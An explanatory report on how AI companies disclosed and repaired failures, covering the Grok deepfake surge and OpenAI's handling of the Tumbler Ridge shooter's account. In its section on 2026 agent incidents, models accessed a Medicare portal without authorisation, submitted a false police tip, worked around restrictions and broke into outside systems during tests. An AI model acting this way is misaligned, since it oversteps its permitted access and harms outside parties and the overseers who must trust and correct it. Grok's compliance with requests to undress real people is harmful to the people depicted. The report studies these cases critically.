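Even an accurate statement may describe something a company has only promised to do. Popchanovska and colleagues count announced measures the same way as completed ones, and warn that their labels do not establish that anyone carried the measures out. The technology site CNET, which had published AI-written articles full of errors, told its staff one January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. A label can also reflect the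 actions of the wrong company. One record about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as having killed two of his sons is labeled "restriction" because the article mentions that Apple had suspended a different AI tool.

Press coverage also skews the totals, because reporters hear about lawsuits and fines but seldom hear that an engineer has retrained a model or tightened a classifier. The databases therefore understate these repairs and probably overstate the role of courts.

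### Deny, diminish or rebuild

Companies make public statements about failures to protect their reputations. Situational crisis communication theory, developed by the communication scholar Timothy Coombs, sorts these statements into three strategies, called deny, diminish and rebuild. To deny, a company says there was no crisis, attacks its accuser or blames someone else. To diminish, it offers an excuse or argues that the harm was not so bad. To rebuild, it apologises or pays compensation. According to the theory, the choice depends on how much responsibility the public places on the company.

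In an unusual case of denial, Air Canada blamed its own chatbot, which in Coombs's terms is scapegoating. The chatbot, on the airline's website, had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline admitted that the answer was misleading and said it would update the chatbot, but it refused the refund. It then argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The case also shows the difference between repair and redress, because updating the chatbot would help future customers but would not compensate the one who had already paid full fare.

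xAI has tried more than one strategy. It shifted the blame for Grok's remarks about South Africa, then apologised outright two months later when Grok praised Hitler. When reporters asked about Grok's sexualised images the following winter, an automatic reply accused the established media of lying. Meta's claim that its rules on children and romance were an error is an excuse, and its complaint that New Mexico had cherry-picked messages is an attack on the accuser. OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update comes closer to rebuilding, because it admitted a bad decision as well as a bad result.

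Companies can also comply with a regulator while denying that they broke the law. After a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information in 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the problems and then restored the service. It said throughout that it believed it was complying with European privacy law.

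Coombs's theory is of little help in understanding safety, because an apology can restore a company's reputation without changing its chatbot. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore borrow a model from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a matter of control. Regulators constrain companies, managers constrain engineers, and engineers constrain the machine. Each can do so only if information about what is going wrong reaches them from the level below. Denial interrupts that flow, so the people who could order a correction learn about the problem late or not at all. For this reason, Popchanovska and colleagues classify denial as a response that can prolong the harm rather than as a weak form of repair.

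Only 288 of nearly 24,000 labels were for avoidance and denial. One of those went to an executive who told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you", which is dismissive but doesn't deny anything. The true figure is still likely to be higher, because a company that keeps quiet rarely generates a news story.

### When the company knew, and whom it told

Outsiders can work out how long a company stayed silent about a failure only if the dates later become public. In 2026 they became public in unusual detail, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as browsing websites, running code or filling in forms. The incidents happened during AI companies' own training and testing and involved no public chatbot, so they are not strictly guardrail failures. But the same companies also run the most popular chatbots, and they faced the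 same decision about whom to tell and when.

The most heavily criticised case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs reached parts of a Medicare statistics website that the government says were not public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports in the Guardian and elsewhere, gives the fullest timeline. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and test runs after a July incident that affected Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On 10 September, it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website.

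The disclosure came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI took a little over eight weeks to notice what its model had done, which is a failure of monitoring. It then knew for nearly four weeks before the Australian government did. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). Richard Marles, who had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September while acting as prime minister, said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

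The government also lost time. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. It told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra. Both sides could have moved faster, and OpenAI chose a slow channel by using a general inbox to report that outside software had been inside a government server.

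The two sides also disagreed about what the model had done. OpenAI said it had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that investigators were still examining this allegation and that OpenAI's published account did not confirm it. Both sides said they had no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's personal records. The dispute makes the delay more serious, because technical evidence is easier to gather in the days after a breach than three months later.

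OpenAI responded quickly once the story was public. On 28 September, four days after Albanese's announcement, it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised for both the access and its handling of the response. It named four affected agencies and set up a local taskforce on cyber risks from AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee in Sydney and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Altman did not attend the hearing (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

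This was fairly thorough rebuilding in Coombs's sense. But the apology followed a prime minister's public anger, and it's hard to know how much of this response Australia would have received without it.

The Medicare breach was one of many. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The public therefore learned of most of them at least two months after they happened. In publishing these cases, OpenAI was more open than the law generally requires, but the dates suggest that it was catching up on a backlog.

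On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes cases where Claude exploited a weakness in a website's software, submitted a sensitive form, or worked around a restriction. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and did not name the organisations. It said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

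On 18 July, Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form as though it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam, and no detective had received it. They were still angry, and *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports their complaint that they had heard nothing for months. Their statement began, "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families." *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials later met Anthropic's representatives.

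Anthropic's word "minimal" is accurate if it means that no detective's time was wasted, but a spam filter did more to prevent that than any of Anthropic's safeguards. The company attributed most of the behaviour in its report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, and said it was changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

### The case for telling people quickly

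Disclosing a failure quickly lets the people affected protect themselves. Services Australia could not fix a weakness it did not know about, and for 84 days anyone else who found it could have used it. The same applies to chatbots. If a stranger alters a woman's photograph, she can ask websites to remove the altered picture only once she knows it exists. A parent who hears that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations may reconsider how their child uses it.

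Often only the company can alert others to a failure. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records all summer but had no reason to think software had written it. Most chatbot failures are even harder for outsiders to notice, because they happen in private conversations that only the user and the company can read. If the company says nothing, Leveson's flow of information stops at the first step, and regulators and researchers have little to work with.

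When a company discloses a failure, it can also affect other companies. Anthropic's October report led the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Other developers run similar tests with similar models, so a fault in one company's setup is a good reason for the rest to check theirs.

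### The case for waiting

OpenAI argued in Australia that its facts were incomplete. Early accounts of a failure are often wrong, and a wrong account can alarm or reassure people without good reason. Anthropic ran into this problem after choosing to disclose quickly. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cyber security tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

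Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, it said it had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, while preparing material for the evaluation group METR, Anthropic found these transcripts and, in them, a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

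A slower first search might have caught the fourth incident before the July announcement, but it would also have delayed the news of the other three. The correction did Anthropic little harm beyond some embarrassment. A company with incomplete facts therefore has good reason to label an early notice as preliminary, but little reason to withhold it. OpenAI came to much the same view after the Medicare breach.

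Copycat misuse is a stronger objection. If a company publishes exactly how somebody got past a safeguard, others can try the same method before it is fixed. Anyone with an account can try to exploit a chatbot's weakness, and a trick that works on one company's model may work on another's. Anthropic left organisations unnamed and described each case only briefly, citing the risk of exposing weaknesses and the organisations' own wishes.

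Software companies that learn of a flaw have long told the system's owner privately, allowed time for a repair, and published the details later. This practice works fairly well for AI failures when there is an owner to tell, but less well when the weakness is in the model itself, because the company that would receive the warning also decides how long the public should wait for the details.

Privacy matters most when a chatbot has harmed a user. A conversation about suicide may contain things the person never told anyone, and a published account that gives an age, a town and a date could identify them to their neighbours even without a name. Relatives may not want the story told. The agent incidents raised fewer privacy concerns, although a company that named the Philadelphia murder could have put a bereaved family back in the news because an AI agent had filled in a form. A company can usually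 respect privacy by publishing the date, the type of failure and the number of people affected, and leaving out the conversation. Privacy does not justify withholding information about the failure from the affected person or their family.

These objections are mostly about how much to publish. They are much weaker against a short, early, private warning to whoever has been harmed. Both the Australian government and the Philadelphia police complained about the lack of such a warning.

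Companies also have a less respectable reason to hesitate, because disclosing failures attracts bad publicity. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, reported what it found and got headlines about furious police. A competitor that never looked would have had nothing to report and would have avoided that coverage. As long as disclosure is voluntary, the number of incidents a company publishes will partly depend on how hard it has looked, and a company that reports none may not have kept records of them.

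## What happened when Grok sexualised photographs of real people?

In late December 2025, people on X flooded Grok with requests to undress women in photographs, and the chatbot posted the results as public replies. Victims, reporters and researchers could see them without waiting for xAI to disclose the failure, so the public part of the case is unusually well documented.

### From written requests to an "Edit Image" button

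The best record of how the product changed is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It reports on an investigation into xAI and its sister company X Corp., which runs X. People can reach Grok in three ways:

- xAI runs the @Grok account on X, which replies publicly when a user tags it.
- X Corp. provides Grok on X, a chat window inside the social network.
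- xAI runs the standalone Grok app and website.

In the chat window, the app and the website, nobody else sees an image unless the user shares it.

Grok on X gained image generation in August 2024, using another company's model. In December xAI switched to its own model, Aurora, and offered it on the standalone version of Grok too. The @Grok account began making images from written requests in March 2025, and about a month later it could also edit existing pictures. In July xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit. This helps people restore family photographs, but it also makes fake pictures of real women more convincing.

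NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* recounts two earlier warnings. In August, xAI added a "Spicy" mode for adult content, and The Verge reported that it produced topless images of Taylor Swift that the user had not asked for. In October, Musk replied to a post about an AI video of a sexualised robot by complaining that xAI's competitors "do better deep fakes".

On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X.

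The button, which made editing a stranger's photograph an ordinary feature of the network, can't be the whole explanation. The Commissioner said the concerns arose mainly from @Grok, which had been able to edit pictures for about eight months. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies online platforms, reports that users were already asking @Grok to undress people and that such requests grew throughout December.

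### Why the public replies mattered

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps in the older way of making a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake sexual image of a real person. The abuser had to find a tool, obtain and upload a picture of the victim, generate the fake in private, and then distribute it somewhere else. On X, one reply to @Grok replaced all four steps, because the tool was already there, the photograph usually was too, and the result was published automatically.

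The fakes also tended to appear in replies to the original photographs. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person who mentioned Grok had not written the original post. A woman could share a holiday picture and find a sexualised copy directly underneath, where her friends and colleagues could see it. Bouchaud also found teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request to Grok. Men then asked for sexual or degrading versions, which Grok supplied.

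Each successful reply also showed everyone reading the thread what they could ask for.

### The first days of January

X Corp. and xAI told the Commissioner that they had become aware of the problem and begun investigating on 28 December, but xAI said nothing publicly. The @Grok account did post an apology for a sexualised image of two girls whom it estimated to be between 12 and 16, but a user had asked Grok to write it, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) pointed out. Many people took the apology as the company's admission. The post included a statement that xAI was reviewing the matter, though nobody at xAI had said so at that point. A chatbot will apologise for almost anything on request, so the post is poor evidence of what xAI knew or intended.

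On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that the @Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, since the trend was already spreading, but Musk's posts gave it a very large audience.

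In his first substantive response, on 3 January, Musk said that anyone making illegal content with Grok "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Grok itself did not change. On 5 January a woman replied to a sexualised picture of herself, "Immediately delete this." The next day X's head of product, Nikita Bier, celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images.

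### How many images were there?

Researchers made four attempts to measure the surge in sexualised images while it was happening or soon afterwards. Bouchaud had the AI model Gemini examine 20,000 of @Grok's images, and checked 100 by hand. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted a single day's output in early January, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then reviewed a selection themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample and scaled up the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's calculation.

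| Who counted | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of the sample |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day's @Grok images | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec–8 Jan | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
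| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |

The estimates are closer together when converted to daily rates. Oh's hourly figure comes to about 160,000 images a day, the Times estimate to 200,000 and the CCDH's to about 270,000. The CCDH counted men and children as well as women, so its figure should be the highest.

The CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images depends much more on its definition of "sexualised" than on chance. The sample was large, so if it was random, sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way. The CCDH counted any picture of a person in revealing clothing, including swimwear, as well as pictures showing sexual positions or fluids intended to look sexual. It didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11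 Days*, so Musk's own bikini picture would presumably have counted. The figure is therefore a good estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted, and an upper estimate of how many violated somebody's wishes.

The CCDH's classifier, a small OpenAI model, also made mistakes. It had an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of sexualised images it found with the share of its flags that were correct (Red Hot Cyber). People checked every image that seemed to show a child and confirmed 101, from which the CCDH estimated a total of 23,338. Because the sample contained so few of these images, sampling error alone means the true total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

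Bouchaud found that about 2% of the sample, or 400 images, showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexualised. A manual check found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. On 14 January, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement did not address either group's findings, which were mostly of children in bikinis or see-through clothes.

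X Corp. told the Commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, because the posts contained CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning intimate pictures of a person, real or generated, that someone made or shared without consent. Dividing 126 by 3 million would not give a removal rate, because the estimates count what Grok made worldwide, while the 126 includes only posts that someone in Canada found and reported and that X's staff decided broke the rules on CSAM or NCII. Those rules are also narrower than the CCDH's definition.

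Many victims would never have reported an image. Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American group that campaigns against sexual assault, told NBC News that victims often don't find out that a picture exists. Reporting may not have helped much either. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X and saw none removed in three weeks, although X quickly took down images that they reported for breach of copyright. The 126 removals show that some of the images were within Canada's reach and broke X's own rules, but they reveal very little about how many images there were.

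xAI told the Commissioner that it had no reliable way to produce such a count for the standalone app and website. All four outside estimates also cover only the @Grok account. Nobody has published a credible total for what people made in private.

### The January restrictions

On 8 January, or 9 January in some accounts, X limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. It complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". The limit sharply reduced the number of images, and payment details make abusers easier to trace, but it did not prevent abuse by subscribers.

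xAI told the Commissioner that it made a second change on 8 January, blocking @Grok from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. Horvath, reporting for NBC News, found that the public account did seem to have stopped. The app, the website and the Grok tab on X still removed people's clothes.

X announced a broader restriction on 14 January. It said that @Grok would no longer alter photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes for any user, including subscribers. X also promised to geoblock the creation of images of people in bikinis or underwear, refusing requests from users in places where such images were illegal (The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026)). As worded, only the restriction on the @Grok account applied worldwide.

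The public account did improve. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall must have come from the earlier measures, because X did not announce the new restriction until the 14th. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

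xAI told the Commissioner that on 14 January it had extended its blocks to the private routes (Grok on X and the standalone version). That same week, nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and each other, clothed, to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January.

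The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the difference could easily be chance. The requests were also hard to misunderstand, because the reporters often said that the person had not consented, and in 17 of the 45 successful cases they said that they would use the picture to degrade the person. In one case, Grok kept making pictures of a man after a reporter said that the man had been abused as a child. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so the safeguard was feasible. A reporter for The Verge tested Grok with pictures of himself and found that it would undress a man for free on the app, the website and X's chat window (Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*).

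Eleven days passed between the start of X's crisis protocol and the first restrictions. In July 2025, xAI had switched off the @grok account within a day of the faulty update that led Grok to praise Hitler. It could have switched off image editing on 28 December, before Musk's posts and before Grok generated most of the 4.4 million images.

### Three countries block Grok

On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, calling sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity (Nangoy (2026), in *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia followed on 11 January. The Philippines, citing laws on child pornography and cybercrime, blocked it on 16 January, two days after X announced its broader restriction.

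The Philippine block was the shortest, ending on 21 January after xAI committed to removing tools that had raised concerns about child safety. Malaysia restored access on 23 January because the company had taken preventive measures, and the Malaysian regulator met X's representatives and said it would keep monitoring (Euronews' *Indonesia allows Grok back online as Elon Musk vows for service improvements* (2026)). By April it was no longer investigating.

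Indonesia kept its ban on Grok for about three weeks and attached the clearest conditions to lifting it. X Corp. sent the communications minister a letter that set out layered measures against misuse and promised to comply with Indonesian law. On 1 February the ministry allowed Grok back "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision" (Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026)). Alexander Sabar, the official responsible for monitoring online services, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", according to Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

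A block stops users in the country from making images, but a man in London can still alter a photograph of a woman in Jakarta. Blocks are mainly useful as leverage. They probably added to the pressure that produced the 14 January restriction, but it's hard to say how much, because Ofcom in Britain and California's attorney general had also opened investigations by then. The governments mostly got assurances in return. Indonesia restored access four days after Reuters' second round of tests, in which Grok still complied with two thirds of the requests. The Reuters reporters were in Britain and the United States, and Grok may have behaved differently in Indonesia, but a ministry relying on the company's letter would have had good reason to run the same test itself.

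### What people could still make

In March xAI extended the paid limit to its own app and website. People without a subscription could no longer use the Imagine tab to make images or videos, and could make only a limited number in the ordinary chat. X Corp. told the Commissioner that month that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but did not give the original number.

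Fontana and colleagues provide the best independent measurement from this period. X had refused them research access to its data, so they used ten accounts of their own to sample @Grok's public replies between 19 February and 27 March. They analysed 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. A multimodal AI model flagged 2,643 as sexualised images made on request, and a person reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and might have consented. Without those, the share is 2.94%.

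The 53% and 3% figures can't be compared to measure a fall in abuse. Bouchaud counted anybody in minimal attire, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one. Fontana and colleagues also have no comparable figures from before the repairs. The two AI Forensics samples are better evidence of a decline.

The 3% is still troubling because it covers a period after both January restrictions. X had said that nobody, including subscribers, could still use @Grok to put real people in revealing clothes, and only subscribers could use it to make images. If the subscriber limit worked, paying customers made these pictures. The 1,526 images came from 839 users, and nine users accounted for a fifth of the images. X says it suspended repeat offenders, and nine accounts publicly asking for hundreds of sexualised pictures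 should have been easy to find.

Some requests were hard for a simple filter to catch because people changed a picture in small steps, or combined text and images that looked harmless separately. Fontana and colleagues therefore argue that safeguards should check the whole conversation, including the source photograph and the resulting image, before anything is published. More than four fifths of the people targeted appeared to be women. Nearly a quarter seem to have been private individuals, but that is a rough estimate because the model used to classify people by public role was right only 52% of the time.

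In April NBC News still found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women, made by users with Grok, that had appeared on X over the previous month. There seemed to be far fewer than in January, none showed a naked woman, and none appeared to show a minor. Most disappeared after NBC asked about them. X replied that it prohibited undressing real people and that it analysed, in real time, attempts to evade its safeguards.

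In June WIRED searched hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised deepfakes, some far more explicit than those on X. They included images of celebrities and the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The companies removed the material without answering WIRED's questions (International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*). ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked WIRED's test requests, while Gemini refused one and fulfilled another. Researchers told WIRED that the filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users on deepfake forums were also complaining about the filters, which is a fairly good sign that they had some effect.

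xAI has also given itself a harder job than most of its rivals. Musk has said that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as an R-rated film would. A company that refuses nearly all sexual images doesn't have to work out whether the person in one exists. xAI's filters have to make that judgment every time, and when they get it wrong a real person pays for it.

### "Adversarial users"

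Throughout the case, Musk's companies have blamed the people who typed the requests. They told the Commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and that "adversarial users" had deliberately got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. At a Dutch court hearing in March, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. In July it sued a user it accused of making CSAM with Grok.

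The users who made these images did wrong, and in some places committed a crime. Some certainly worked to evade the filters, especially after January. For the first two weeks, though, the failure was mostly a missing guardrail. In Bouchaud's sample, the most common words in the requests included "remove", "bikini" and "clothing", and AI Forensics concluded that simple, straightforward requests had been enough. xAI's filters at the time included checks for particular words, such as "child", but such checks do not stop somebody who asks in plain English for a woman in a bikini. The Commissioner also rejected the companies' argument, because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

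In November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which by then owned both X and xAI, X repeated that the culprits had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that it had "acted promptly" and that offenders should be prosecuted. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, notes that xAI reports AI-generated CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, but that the centre has said more than 90% of xAI's reports lack the information needed to make them useful.

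## What should a company do when it sees danger in a conversation?

xAI's filters let through plain requests for abusive pictures. OpenAI's monitoring worked better in the case of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. The dispute is mostly about what OpenAI did with the warning.

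### What OpenAI confirmed and what the press reported

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's fullest explanation of how it handled the British Columbia mass shooter's ChatGPT account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. An automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required. The company also confirmed that staff had considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack.

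According to The Peak's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Van Rootselaar had described several scenarios involving gun violence, and some OpenAI employees thought she intended to carry out real violence and urged senior leaders to alert the police. The law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* adds that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity before the leaders decided against a referral. The statement CP24 reported confirms that staff discussed the police, but not how many took part or who took which side. If the Journal is right, some OpenAI employees recognised the danger but could not persuade the company to alert the police.

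Van Rootselaar got back onto ChatGPT after the ban by using a second account, which evaded OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return. The company discovered the account only after the RCMP had announced her name, The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported.

O'Leary did not say when the second account opened. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes a later court filing by OpenAI that helps with the timing. OpenAI told the court that after the autumn 2025 updates to ChatGPT, and a run of replies steering her towards safety, Van Rootselaar complained about the new model and said she would use other AI tools. Her use then fell by more than 90%. Since OpenAI had closed her first account in June, she presumably wrote this on another one. If so, ChatGPT was responding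 to warning signs from a person OpenAI had already banned for violent content, and nobody at the company had connected the two accounts.

### The old threshold and the new one

The policy on OpenAI's website, quoted by CP24, said the company "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's phrase, "credible and imminent planning", sounds narrower, because somebody can be a threat without typing out a plan.

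Both versions depend on the word "imminent". The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it might have concluded in June that it was not imminent. The reviewers may therefore have applied a flawed rule correctly. The rule suits a person who says they are leaving for the school now, but works badly for someone who keeps bringing up shootings and hasn't chosen a day.

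O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user might carry out an attack soon without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of it. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She said that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it found the account today.

Outsiders can't check that last claim without the full criteria and the conversations, and it is easy to make in hindsight. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so at least part of the revision probably began before the attack, but she did not say whether OpenAI had reviewed accounts banned under the old criteria. Without such a review, the new criteria would apply only to new flags, and the original decision on Van Rootselaar's first account would have stood.

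OpenAI also promised the ministers a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems, and referrals to local helplines. By late April it had set up the contact with the RCMP, according to The Next Web (2026). A direct contact matters because a warning about a shooting cannot wait in a general inbox that officials check once a day, which is where OpenAI later reported the Medicare breach.

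### Ministers and an apology

The letter followed a meeting on 24 February to which Solomon had summoned OpenAI's executives. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) writes in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that Solomon was disappointed because the company had brought no "substantial new safety protocols". The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not make changes. The Logic reported that even after O'Leary's letter, Solomon said he lacked details of the proposals.

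In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the account it banned the previous June (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Altman apologised for a specific decision, which is more than many companies do after a failure. He did not say that the law had required OpenAI to tell the police, and the company has since argued in court that the law did not.

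### The arithmetic of false alarms

A hypothetical example shows why a company can't simply forward every flag to the police. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 10 of them are planning an attack. A detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. It produces 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 points to a planner. Even a detector this accurate produces mostly false alarms, because harmless users outnumber planners by about ten million to one.

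Now suppose that staff read every flagged conversation. They clear 99% of the false alarms but mistakenly clear one of the nine planners too. At 20 minutes a conversation, this takes about 3,300 hours, or a year's work for two people. The company then bans the remaining eight planners and 100 other people.

The company then needs a second threshold to decide which of the 108 to report. A strict threshold that requires signs of a target, a method and a date might pick out five of the planners and five others. A looser one might pick out seven planners and 40 others.

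| Stage | Planners, out of 10 | Other people | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| After human review | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Reported under the strict threshold | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Reported under the looser threshold | 7 | 40 | 15% |

In this example, loosening the threshold finds two more people planning attacks and sends the police to 35 more harmless people. Many would accept that trade if each attack could kill eight people. Whether it is worth making also depends on how the police respond to a report. A phone call does little harm, but sending armed officers to the door of somebody in a mental health crisis can do serious harm.

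A perfect detector would find only one more planner than this one. But if the detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, staff would have 100,000 false alarms to read. The easiest improvement is probably to watch for banned people who come back. About one in 14 of the 108 banned people is a planner, compared with one in 10 million users overall, so any new account they open is worth reviewing.

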